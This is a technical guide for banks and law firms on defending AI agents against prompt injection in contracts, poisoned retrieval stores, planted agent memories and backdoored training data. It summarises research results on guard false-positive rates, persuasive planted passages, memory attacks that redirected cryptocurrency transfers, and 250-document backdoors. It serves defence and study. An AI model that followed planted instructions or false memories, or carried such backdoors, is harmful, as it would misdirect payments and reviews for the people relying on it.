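Screening for hidden text can work in practice. In Parauapebas, by most accounts, Galileu flagged the lawyers' white type. But an attacker can also leave the instruction visible. OCR then reads it along with the rest of the page, and comparing the image with the file finds no difference. PhantomLint did not flag any of the six documents with visible instructions in Murray's collection, as Murray intended. In a 60-page contract, a clause telling AI reviewers what to conclude could appear in ordinary type among the definitions, and lawyers who read only the AI's summary would not notice it.

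To find such a clause, software has to judge what the text means. Most guards are small classifiers that score each passage from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to an attack and flag it if the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Bunq's guards had already failed on a short payment description, and a contract is much longer, so a guard has more chances to make a mistake.

### Eleven guards and 1,193 contracts

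Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, published the first false positive rates for guards on legal contracts. All three work for Ivo AI, a contract-review company. They tested eleven open-weight guards, which anyone can download and run, on 683 private commercial contracts and 510 public ones filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

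Small classifiers can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers cut each contract into pieces of 512 tokens (2,048 for two newer guards) and counted a contract as flagged if any piece scored above 0.5. Nobody had tampered with these contracts, so every flag was a false positive.

To measure detection, they added nine kinds of instructions, one at a time, to 60 contracts from each collection. Each instruction told an automated reader what to conclude about a topic in the contract, what to leave out, or which text to rely on. Some were blunt orders, and others imitated contract clauses. The paired score in the table measures how reliably a guard rated the altered contract above its clean original. A perfect guard would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

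| Guard | False positives, private contracts | False positives, public contracts | Paired score, private | Paired score, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.513 | 0.493 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59% | 2.35% | 0.504 | 0.506 |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 1.02% | 0.20% | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98% | 4.12% | 0.648 | 0.682 |
| PIGuard | 8.64% | 11.96% | 0.700 | 0.795 |
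| Horizon Labs | 15.37% | 11.76% | 0.898 | 0.888 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42% | 6.08% | 0.702 | 0.652 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61% | 42.55% | 0.369 | 0.519 |
| TestSavant | 78.62% | 78.04% | 0.476 | 0.646 |
| deepset | 91.36% | 100.00% | 0.828 | 0.588 |
| DistilBERT | 92.39% | 100.00% | 0.681 | 0.563 |

For comparison, the researchers wrote a plain text search with five rules, each matching a familiar attack phrase. It flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones, and it caught 22 percent of the attacks. No guard beat it on both false alarms and detection. The only one with fewer false alarms, the small Prompt Guard 2, caught less than 1 percent of the attacks.

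Horizon Labs' guard, which was trained on attacks planted in documents, had the best paired scores. But its score also tended to rise when the researchers inserted harmless text, so it was partly detecting the edit itself. ProtectAI's second version flagged about a hundred times as many private contracts as its first, so an update isn't necessarily an improvement.

The ranking also changed with the subject of the attack. The results above come from attacks on a question about service levels, such as guaranteed uptime. When the attacks targeted a question about confidentiality instead, ProtectAI v2's paired score on the private contracts rose from 0.369 to 0.765 and deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631.

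### Why contracts confuse guards

Developers built most guards for chat, where a command in the middle of retrieved text looks suspicious. But a contract consists largely of commands, such as that the supplier shall deliver, that the customer must pay, or that one clause applies notwithstanding another. The guard has to distinguish commands addressed to the parties from commands meant to manipulate the AI's review.

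Heimann and colleagues tested guards on 504 sentences that varied in wording, addressee and purpose. Most guards flagged harmless instructions about as often as harmful ones, so they were responding to a sentence's style rather than the requested action. Wolf Defender, the best guard at separating the two, flagged harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones. For Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model given the same sentences, the difference was 98 points.

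Legal style alone does not explain the false alarms. Changing "must" to "shall" made little difference to most guards. A formal contractual opening greatly raised the score of only one guard, ProtectAI v2, about as much as an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions did. Two others, deepset and DistilBERT, gave high scores to almost any contract text longer than about 20 tokens. They seem to react to contracts as unfamiliar material, regardless of content.

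Longer documents make this worse, because each piece is another chance of a false alarm. The median contract in the study had 13 pieces. If each piece had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, the guard would wrongly flag about 12 percent of contracts that long.

Surrounding text can also keep a guard from detecting an attack. ProtectAI v1 flagged three of the four bluntest instructions when tested on them alone, but only 2 percent of the contracts that contained them. In a related finding, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that three guards gave scores of 0.07 or less to a harmlessly worded instruction inside an ordinary document. A vendor's demonstration with short, openly hostile messages therefore reveals little about how a guard will handle a contract.

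*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen guards on the records that agents read, such as bank transactions and calendar entries. It offers the broader explanation that a guard works on text that resembles its training data. PIGuard was trained on more than a thousand examples from one public benchmark. With its threshold set to allow 1 percent false positives, it caught 95 percent of the attacks in that benchmark but 2 percent of those in AgentDojo. In a simulated banking task, it gave its highest score to a message confirming a password change. At its normal threshold, false alarms like this would have stopped 60 percent of all AgentDojo tasks.

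In Liu's test, Horizon Labs' guard raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's harmless records but flagged more than 15 percent of the private contracts. A bank might reasonably use it to screen transaction records, but a law firm would soon switch it off because of the false alarms. Liu advises testing a guard on the documents the agent actually handles and counting the tasks it would block.

Raising the threshold is unlikely to fix a guard that flags too much. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that guards gave the harmless text they blocked very high scores, well above any sensible cutoff. *LongPIBench* (2026) tested nine guards on long documents, and several were useless because they either flagged too much harmless text or missed too many attacks. On academic papers, three guards flagged every harmless document and two missed every attack.

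### Using a language model as the guard

Heimann and colleagues also gave the contracts to two general-purpose language models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. They prompted each model to judge both whom an instruction targeted and what effect it would have. Opus had no false positives and a perfect paired score on both collections. Haiku's false positive rate was 1.67 percent on the private contracts and 5 percent on the public ones, with paired scores of 0.982 and 0.969.

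Haiku's main weakness was that it flagged a harmless instruction about 80 percent of the time. The instruction asked AI reviewers to state one more accurate fact about the contract. The researchers therefore tried a two-stage check, in which Haiku reads everything and Opus reads only what Haiku has flagged. The second stage removed those errors and all the other false positives on the private contracts. The two-stage check caught 90 percent of the attacks, the same share as Haiku alone, and cost 6.5 times less than using Opus for everything. However, Opus can't catch attacks that Haiku misses, because it never reads those documents.

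The false positive rates for the two models were probably measured on fewer contracts than the rates for the small guards. The results table lists them as covering every contract, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 gives 1.67 percent, and none out of 510 gives 5 percent. One in 60 and three in 60 match those rates, and the detection test used 60 contracts from each collection. Opus's zero may therefore mean none in 60.

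All the results have other limits. Ivo AI has a commercial interest in a method that works for contract review, and its staff chose both the attacks and the test. But they released the attacks and prompts, and anyone can repeat the work on the public contracts. The study covered English-language US contracts and did not test hidden text. It also used fixed attacks, so it did not measure what would happen if an opponent revised a clause until it passed.

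A language model used to screen documents also reads the hostile text and could follow instructions in it. It should therefore have no tools, like CaMeL's quarantined model, and should return only a verdict.

### Scope claims

Some clauses, which Heimann and colleagues call scope claims, mislead a reviewer without giving an order. They claim an authority the contract lacks, for instance by stating that the lawyers have already settled an issue or that a topic lies outside the review. A contract can bind the parties, but it does not determine what one party's lawyer checks before signing. An AI reviewer that defers to a scope claim may skip the clause its user asked about.

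None of the eleven guards could reliably detect scope claims, which their makers had not designed them to find. The language models caught some, and Haiku caught more than Opus, which applied the definition of an attack too strictly. In the two-stage check, Opus could therefore overrule Haiku when Haiku was right. A firm that worries about scope claims should send Haiku's alarms about them straight to a person.

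Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found a similar weakness when models turned supplier quotes, safety sheets and customs papers into standard forms. On the most resistant of the five models they tested, a version of Claude Sonnet, four types of attack succeeded in 0 to 5 percent of trials, but attacks that replaced a true fact with a false one succeeded in 45 percent. The researchers suggest that models mistake such text for an ordinary correction, which users often ask them to make.

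Legitimate contracts also refer to side letters and earlier approvals, so a scope claim is a reason to check, not proof of an attack. The reviewer can ask for the side letter or call the lawyer who supposedly approved the terms.

### False alarms in 10,000 contracts

PIGuard had a false positive rate of 8.64 percent on the private contracts. Suppose a company receives 10,000 contracts, of which 10 are hostile. At that rate, PIGuard would wrongly flag about 863 of the 9,990 harmless contracts. Even if it caught all ten hostile ones, only about one flagged contract in 87 would be hostile. Reviewing the false alarms at ten minutes each would take about 144 hours.

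The five-rule text search would raise about 29 false alarms and, at the rate in the study, catch two of the ten.

A model with a measured false-alarm rate of zero may still raise false alarms. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* harmless contracts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent. For 683 contracts, the limit is about 0.4 percent, or up to 44 false alarms among the 9,990. If Opus's result comes from only 60 contracts, the limit is about 5 percent, or nearly 490 false alarms. The true figure may be far lower, but the company won't know until it has run the model on several hundred of its own contracts.

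Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in real files when they tested general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector, DataSentinel, caught 87 of the 100, but less than 1% of its alarms were correct. Another, Prompt Guard, caught only five.

### What to do with a flagged document

The firm should first quarantine the document by keeping it away from the agent, the searchable document store and the agent's memory. The agent's user should see that a document is missing and why. Otherwise an answer based on the remaining files could look complete.

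Next, someone should save the original file exactly as it arrived, along with the email or upload record that came with it. A plain-text copy is not enough, because the conversion removes the evidence that text was hidden. The reviewer should work on a copy of the original.

A person then examines the passage that caused the alarm. Zhang and colleagues checked three things in each résumé, and they suit contracts and invoices too:

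1. Is the passage really in the file, at the place the software reported?
2. Can a person see it on the page?
3. Does its meaning suggest a deliberate attempt to influence an automated reader?

The third question matters most when the text is visible. A reviewer can check for hidden text without special software by copying the page into a plain-text editor and looking for words that the page does not show. The law firm Mintz (2026) advises employers to check résumés for hidden content and notes that some recruitment systems expose it by stripping the formatting. Asking the agent whether the passage influenced it does not replace these checks.

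If the passage is harmless, the reviewer releases the document and records the reason, so that the next file made from the same template takes less time to review. If it isn't, the firm usually still has to deal with the document, since a contract containing malicious instructions may need a reply by a deadline. A lawyer can read it without the agent. If the only problem is hidden text, the agent can work from an OCR copy once someone has checked it against the page.

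Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard alert a lawyer instead of blocking the review. They found that some guards' scores depended mostly on which contract the guard was reading, so automatic blocking could delay one party's contracts for reasons unrelated to risk. Too many false alarms would also tire reviewers, as too many approval requests do. An agent that can send money or change records should still wait for the reviewer's decision. For a tool that only drafts notes for a lawyer, a warning beside the suspicious clause may be enough, provided the lawyer reads the clause itself and not the tool's summary.

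## Protecting document stores and agent memory from planted entries

A document that passes screening usually goes into a document store, where it can affect answers for years. An agent may also copy part of it into its own memory. In one experiment, planting a single passage per question caused an ordinary RAG system to get wrong more than 80% of the questions it had answered correctly before. Filters that compare passages with one another can cut the success rate of such attacks to a few percent, but only if most of the retrieved passages are genuine. An agent that can send money needs a stricter rule: software must record where each entry came from and block any action supported only by entries from outsiders.

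### How a planted passage reaches an answer

A RAG system chooses passages by similarity. A program called an encoder turns each stored passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a user asks a question, the system turns that into a vector too and gives every passage a score:

score(*Q*, *T*) = similarity(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

Here *Q* is the question, *T* is a passage, and *f* and *g* are the encoders for questions and passages, which may be the same program. The system passes the *k* highest-scoring passages to the model. Suppose *k* is 3 and the best legitimate passages score 0.82, 0.78 and 0.71. A planted passage that scores 0.75 would replace the one at 0.71. The score measures only how closely a passage's subject matches the question's, so a false or outdated passage can rank as high as a true one.

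Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a successful attack. The system must retrieve the planted passage, and the model must then adopt its claim. The chance of success is therefore roughly a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, once retrieved)

Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, measured how often a planted passage is retrieved and how often the model then gives the false answer. For each of 921 factual questions, Korn added one false passage to a collection of about 2.68 million Wikipedia passages. A plainly written false passage reached the top ten results for about 61.5 percent of the questions, and when it did, the model gave the false answer 52.1 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates (0.615 × 0.521) gives an overall rate of about 32 percent, close to the measured 32.8 percent.

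Korn then tried passages adapted from a published attack, which matched the question more closely and cast doubt on the sources that disagreed. The system retrieved these passages almost every time, and the attack succeeded on 83.0 percent of the questions. Of the 50-point increase, Korn attributes 32 points to more persuasive wording and 18 to better retrieval. A defence that only makes planted passages harder to retrieve would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

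### From five planted passages to one

PoisonedRAG was the first systematic attack of this kind. Zou and colleagues planted five passages for each target question in collections of millions of texts, without seeing the collections or querying the model. The model then gave the wrong answer they had chosen to 90 to 97 percent of the questions. The size of the collections gave little protection because a planted passage competes only with others on the same subject.

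As Korn points out, the system in that test passed only five passages to the model, so the planted ones could fill the whole context and leave no legitimate evidence to weigh against them. Korn's own test, which puts one planted passage among legitimate ones, is closer to what a firm might face. It compares four designs that all use GPT-5-mini. The attack rates in the table count only questions that a design answered correctly before the attack.

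| Design | How it answers | Correct without an attack | Success of a plain false passage | Success of a persuasive one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RAG | Reads the top ten passages once | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| Agentic RAG | Decides what to search for and when to stop | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| Debate | Gives each passage to a separate agent, and the agents argue | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |
| Recursive model | Writes code to sift about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

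Letting the agent search again improves results with little delay, raising the median time per answer from 6.4 to 11.0 seconds. It helps more against ordinary errors than against a skilled attacker. 63 percent of agentic RAG's wrong answers repeated phrases from the persuasive passage, compared with 34 percent of simple RAG's. The recursive model resisted best but took 79.5 seconds, and Korn could not tell whether it reasoned better or merely had far more honest passages to outweigh the false one. The debate design often failed to commit to an answer even without an attack, perhaps because Korn's version differed from the original.

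Users would seldom have received a warning. Korn estimates that under the persuasive attack, simple RAG both gave the right answer and pointed out the contradiction in only 3 to 4 percent of cases. The best design did so in about 10 percent.

In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also planted one document per question and reported success rates from 61 to 91 percent. But they used small samples of the usual collections. One sample had fewer than 130 honest passages, taken from a collection of 2.7 million, and the largest had 9,139. The rates therefore can't be compared with those from full collections, although a firm's folder on one type of contract may be just as small. They did not test any defences.

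### True passages from one side

An attacker can also mislead a RAG system with documents that are accurate but one-sided. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, added such documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. A separate model scored each answer +1 for supporting the proposition, −1 for opposing it and 0 for neutrality. When the added documents made up 18.9 percent of a topic's documents on average, the answers of all four models tested shifted towards the favoured side. The shift grew as the researchers added more documents.

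Fact-checking doesn't catch this, because the bias lies in the selection and every statement in the documents may be true. A filter that looks for passages on unusual subjects may also miss the added documents, since they discuss the same subject as the honest ones.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues put a small program between the search and the model. It classifies each retrieved passage by the side it takes, then passes on two in favour, two against and one neutral, with an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the average score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350 on the scale from −1 to +1. Classification on a graphics processor added about 1.5 percent to the response time.

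The quota suits questions on which both sides have a reasonable case. If courts enforced a certain clause in 18 of 20 rulings, showing a lawyer two rulings on each side would misleadingly make the law look unsettled. The program also can't supply an opposing passage that the store doesn't contain.

### A precedent bank and a policy library

These experiments used encyclopedia articles, web text and public debates, so what they mean for a firm's private collection is an inference.

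A law firm's precedent bank holds model clauses, past contracts and advice for its lawyers to reuse. Outsiders usually can't write to it directly, but after a deal closes, a lawyer may save the signed contract, including clauses that the other side drafted. An associate who later asks an agent for "our usual limit on liability" might get a figure that the firm once accepted reluctantly. Someone who planted such a clause on purpose could easily get the agent to retrieve it, because contracts use the same terms that lawyers search for.

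One-sided material may be the more realistic danger for legal research. A business with an interest in a disputed point of law could send the firm many accurate briefings that all argue for the same side. If staff file them, an agent's summary of the dispute could favour that business's position.

A bank's policy library sets out rules for staff, such as when a cash deposit needs extra checks. Outsiders have fewer ways into it, so an attacker is more likely to be a dishonest employee or someone with stolen credentials. But the most common misleading passage is probably an old version of a genuine policy. Korn uses the plainly written false passage to represent such ordinary errors, and that passage overturned nearly a third of simple RAG's correct answers. The bank would benefit from removing superseded policies even if nobody attacked it.

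Korn also found that questions with short factual answers tended to be vulnerable in all four designs, while questions with longer, multi-part answers were more resistant. Many questions put to these collections have short answers, such as a liability cap, a notice period or a reporting threshold.

### Why a false memory outlasts the session

A planted passage in a document store misleads an agent only when a search returns it. A planted memory can also affect the agent's behavior in unrelated tasks, because the agent may treat it as its own experience or its user's preference.

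An agent with memory starts each session with an empty context, to which its software adds saved notes that seem relevant to the new request. When the session ends, the software saves new notes, often after summarising them or linking them to older ones. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user prefers to forward outgoing invoices to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory might save the preference and forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

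A false note in an agent's memory can spread. If the agent retrieves the note, acts on it and saves a record of what it did, the memory contains a second entry with the same false content. Deleting the original leaves that entry in place.

*MemoryDojo* tested five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. It added hostile text to one tool result and left the later requests and tool results unchanged. All five systems were susceptible, though to very different degrees. Revising the hostile text to suit a particular memory system raised the attack's success by roughly 2 to 31 percent.

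Checking notes as the agent saves them is not enough. *MemPoison* (2026), another benchmark, found that such checks are much weaker against attacks that go beyond a directly false entry, including entries that do harm only in combination or only when a later situation triggers them.

### Fake memories in cryptocurrency agents

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked agents built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for bots that trade and transfer cryptocurrency. ElizaOS bots managed more than $25 million in total. The researchers connected their own agent to a wallet and an account on the social network X. A simple request in a public reply made the agent send them a small amount of real ether. They stopped this attack by marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it.

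The same defence failed against planted memory. ElizaOS kept one history for all users and platforms, and the researchers inserted a false record into it through a Discord message. The agent's visible reply dealt only with a harmless question. When a different user, who had never seen that message, later made a legitimate transfer request on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network.

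Patlan and colleagues then built a benchmark of more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks. Ordinary prompt injection almost never worked against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but planted memories succeeded in 55.1 percent of cases against the most advanced reasoning model in the test. The researchers placed the false entries directly in memory, so this rate measures how often the attack works once the entries are there, not how often an attacker would manage to plant them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but *MemoryDojo*, which tested the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, suggests that better models have not removed the weakness.

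Additional training was the most effective defense. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open-weight model on examples of blockchain requests with planted memories. On 121 attacks against single-step tasks, the success rate fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent. Warnings in the system prompt stopped only about 30 percent of attacks. However, the training examples closely resembled the test, and the researchers did not report the same gain on tasks with several steps.

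A firm can give each user or client a separate memory, so that one customer's message can't alter what the agent remembers about another. This removes the route from Discord to X and requires no training. However, a supplier's false invoice could still affect later work for the company that received it.

### Who can write, and where each entry came from

Most published defences take effect after an attacker has got a passage into the store. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 135 works. In 42 of the 64 papers mainly about attacks, the attacker planted content before the search. Only four of the 56 papers mainly about defences protected the stored content itself, through measures such as integrity checks, provenance and repair. Few studies have therefore measured the most obvious precaution, controlling who may add or change entries.

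The firm can let any lawyer propose a document for a precedent bank but require a designated editor to approve it. It can limit a policy library to documents that come from the team that owns each policy and have start and end dates. An agent should not be able to write to either. These rules prevent a stranger's document from entering automatically, but they don't stop a dishonest editor from adding one.

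Provenance is a reliable record of where an item came from, who wrote it and whether anyone has changed it. The person who uploaded a document may not be its author. If an associate saves a contract, the record should still list the other side as the author of clause 12. Otherwise the clause appears to be the firm's own work.

An agent's memory has the same problem in a more serious form. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) calls it laundering and describes three ways it can happen. The agent may summarise a hostile page, so that the note looks like the agent's own. A trusted tool may repeat an attacker's text. Or an attacker may plant several entries that seem to confirm each other. CaMeL and FIDES track the origin of data while an agent works on a task, but that does not help in the next session if the memory stores the text without its origin label.

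Louck's system fixes a label to each entry when the agent saves it. The software sets the label according to the channel through which the text arrived, such as the user, an approved tool or an outside document, and ignores what the text claims about itself. Anything the agent derives from an untrusted entry gets the untrusted label too. If such an entry determines an important detail of an action, such as the payee, the software blocks the action unless one of two things happens:

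- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the detail.
- The user approves that exact action, including the payee and the amount, and the approval works only once.

Suppose the accounts-payable agent has saved a note from the £4,200 invoice saying that the stationery supplier has changed banks. The note carries the invoice's untrusted label, so next month the software would block payments to the new account until, for example, the supplier register and the bank had both confirmed it. A second invoice with the same account number would not count as confirmation. A supplier portal that feeds the register should not count as a second source either, because the two would not be independent.

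In tests on eight leading models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68 percent of the time against other defences and never against Louck's. A computer check of a simplified version, with three memory entries and up to two sessions, proved that no sequence of steps led from an untrusted entry to an unapproved action. Both results assume that the labels are correct. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the tool's output still gets a trusted label, which is why Louck requires two sources. The rule governs only actions, so an untrusted note can still slant an answer, although the agent can show the user where the note came from.

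A firm can apply the same idea to documents by keeping separate stores for approved material, unreviewed internal files and documents from outsiders. An agent asked about the firm's policy would search only the approved store, so it would not retrieve a passage planted in another store. An agent reviewing an opponent's documents would search the outside store and label its answer as based on outside documents. None of the experiments described here measured how much this separation helps. The main drawback is that staff must spend time keeping the approved store complete, because people will search the other stores if it isn't.

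### Checking whether passages agree

Some jobs need a mixed collection. For these, researchers have built filters that compare the retrieved passages before the model answers.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) filters passages by measuring how each one changes the internal state of a second model. The model processes the question alone and then with one passage at a time. The filter subtracts the part of the change that all the passages share, which mostly reflects their common topic, and looks for the direction in which most passages shift the state. It discards passages that shift the state in other directions and keeps at most half of the original set.

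With one planted passage among ten, RAGSentinel cut the attack success rate with Llama 3.1 8B from 38 to 3 percent on one set of questions. Accuracy without an attack also fell on that set, from 78 to 71 percent, because the filter sometimes removed useful passages. On another set, accuracy without an attack fell from 86 to 72 percent. The average time per question rose from about half a second to one second.

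Quan and colleagues proved that the filter removes every planted passage under certain conditions, including that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted and that planted and honest passages have clearly different effects on the second model. In practice, protection weakened before half the passages were planted. With two planted passages among ten, attacks succeeded less than 14 percent of the time, but from about four onwards the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Attackers who knew how the filter worked did only slightly better than others, with success rising from 8 to 11 percent in one case. These attackers had no access to the second model, and the researchers leave attacks with that access as an open problem.

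*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) combines three filters. One groups the retrieved passages with a different encoder and keeps the largest group. Another looks for signs that someone assembled a passage to match a particular question. A language model can also compare each passage with what it learned in training and remove those that clearly contradict it. With five planted passages among a much larger retrieved set, the attack success rate fell from 67 to 3 percent, 87 to 14 percent and 64 to 4 percent on three sets of questions.

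TRIS did worst on questions that require facts from several passages, as much legal research does. Accuracy on these remained 16 points below its level without an attack. TRIS also did worse against an attacker who rephrased the planted text to avoid the second filter. These attacks succeeded 32 percent of the time. Having the language model check every passage lowered that to 15 percent but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test attackers who knew more about the system.

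The language model's check would probably do little to protect a private collection. The model's training data may include who starred in a film, but it doesn't include a bank's internal limits, and TRIS keeps any passage that the model can't check.

Majority agreement can be harmful in a policy library. If a search returns the current policy and six older versions that agree with each other, a filter that trusts the majority could discard the only correct document. The honest-majority assumption therefore requires most passages to be correct today, not just honestly written. For policies, a store of approved documents with end dates is better than a vote.

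### Tracing an answer to its passages

The software should save each answer with the identifier and version of every passage it gave the model, so that someone can investigate which passages produced an answer that looks wrong. The model's own citations are not a substitute, because the model may leave out a passage that influenced it.

This record shows what the model received but not which passage mattered most. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a tool that calculates how strongly each word in a passage affects the model's tendency to begin an answer. If the same influential words recur in several passages, TRACE checks them again and raises an alarm. Those words often include the false answer the attacker wanted.

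At its most sensitive setting, TRACE detected more than 90 percent of attacks in nearly every test. At a balanced setting, it detected more than 80 percent and raised false alarms on about 13 percent of harmless questions. An older method, RAGForensics, starts with an answer that someone suspects and asks a language model to find the passages responsible. In one comparison, TRACE detected 99 percent of attacks in 1.2 seconds per question, compared with 96 percent in 9 seconds for RAGForensics.

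TRACE relies on an attacker planting several passages that repeat one answer. In these tests, the attacker prepared five passages for each question and the system retrieved five. A single planted passage would probably escape detection because its words would not recur. Legitimate passages that agree can also cause false alarms. The false positive rate was 39 percent on 17 questions where at least three legitimate passages supported the same answer. The rate could be even higher in a precedent bank, where the same standard clause appears in hundreds of contracts.

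RAGSentinel treats agreement among passages as a sign of honesty, while TRACE treats it as a sign of a coordinated attack. Either can be right, and the text alone may not show which. Provenance helps, because ten matching passages from one uploader on one afternoon deserve less trust than ten from different authors over several years. TRACE needs access to the model's internal calculations, so a firm can't run it on a model that a vendor offers only as an online service.

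### Removing a planted entry

After finding a planted document, the firm has to remove its passages from the search index as well as the file from the folder, or the agent may keep retrieving them. Staff should also look for summaries and reports that drew on the document, since these may be stored under a colleague's name.

Memory is harder to clean because false notes spread. Rollback, which restores the memory to a copy saved before the attack, requires regular dated copies and a log of what the agent saved in each session. *MemoryDojo* identified the first poisoned entries by comparing the memory before and after the session in which the hostile text arrived, and an operator with saved copies could do the same. Louck's system logs its decisions and makes each entry depend mathematically on the one before, so later changes to old entries are detectable.

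Restoring an old copy also deletes every genuine note saved since that copy was made. If the invoice arrived in March and nobody noticed the problem until June, the company would lose three months of the agent's notes or have to review them one by one. Origin labels would shorten the review, because staff could start with entries derived from outside documents.

There is little evidence on how well such repairs work. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studies false memories that stay inactive until a later session, does not systematically test deletion, correction or review by users, and lists these among the directions for further research. After a rollback, the company should therefore test the agent with the kinds of request that the false note affected. It also has to check the supplier register and past payments, because restoring the agent's memory does not reverse what the agent did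 while the note was there.

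## Checking training data and trained models

A firm can delete a planted document or a false memory, but a poisoned model stays poisoned until someone retrains or replaces it. In 2025 researchers found that 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of each of four sizes. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a backdoor because they rarely contain its trigger. A bank or law firm cannot inspect the data used to train a model it rents, but it can control which records it uses for its own training and what it lets the model do.

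### Where poison can enter

In pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions, refuses harmful requests and uses tools. A firm may fine-tune it again on its own records, such as past invoices and the decisions to approve them. Some developers also train on user feedback, such as upvotes and downvotes.

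| Stage | Who could plant poison | What a bank or law firm controls |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anyone who can publish text on the web | Only which model it chooses |
| Fine-tuning on the firm's own records | Customers, suppliers, opponents, staff and data vendors | Which records it uses, and whether it fine-tunes at all |
| Learning from user feedback | Any user who can rate answers | The whole process if it runs the training, otherwise at most whether the vendor may use its data |
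| Downloading a finished model | Whoever trained, altered or uploaded it | Where it gets the file and how it checks it |

A firm that buys data only partly controls even the fine-tuning stage. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) studies an attacker who supplies a small part of the fine-tuning data and has no other access to training. The firm may also download adapters, small add-on files that change how a model behaves. According to *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a malicious adapter can keep its backdoor even after someone merges it with a harmless one.

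Poisoning is also a risk when banks train a joint fraud model without sharing customer data. Each bank trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. Zeng and colleagues point out that privacy rules bar the server's operator from looking at the records, so one dishonest bank can send changes that were learned from poisoned data or made up.

### The same 250 documents at every size

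Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in the largest pretraining experiments on poisoning up to that time.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and ran each configuration three times, which made 72 models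 in all.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. Gibberish is harmless, and researchers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. They could not have tested a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests at that stage, because a model without safety training complies anyway. They detected gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly garbled. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

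The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training text | Poisoned text | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% |

A developer that tolerated contamination of up to 0.001 percent would reject the smaller model's data and accept the larger model's, although the backdoor worked equally well in both. The developer could get the smaller model's data under the limit by adding harmless text, without removing any poisoned documents.

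Percentages do matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones of the same design, trained for the same time on the same amount of text. The damage followed the approximate rule

Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where Δ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, *ε* is the poisoned share, and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. A developer therefore needs the share to predict general damage and the number of documents to judge the risk of a backdoor.

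### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The researchers fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

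Here *n* is the total number of examples, *β* is the number of poisoned ones, and the rate is how often the model complies with harmful requests that contain the trigger. For a rate of 80 percent, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Other formulas would fit the same results, so these figures illustrate the pattern but do not set a safe limit.

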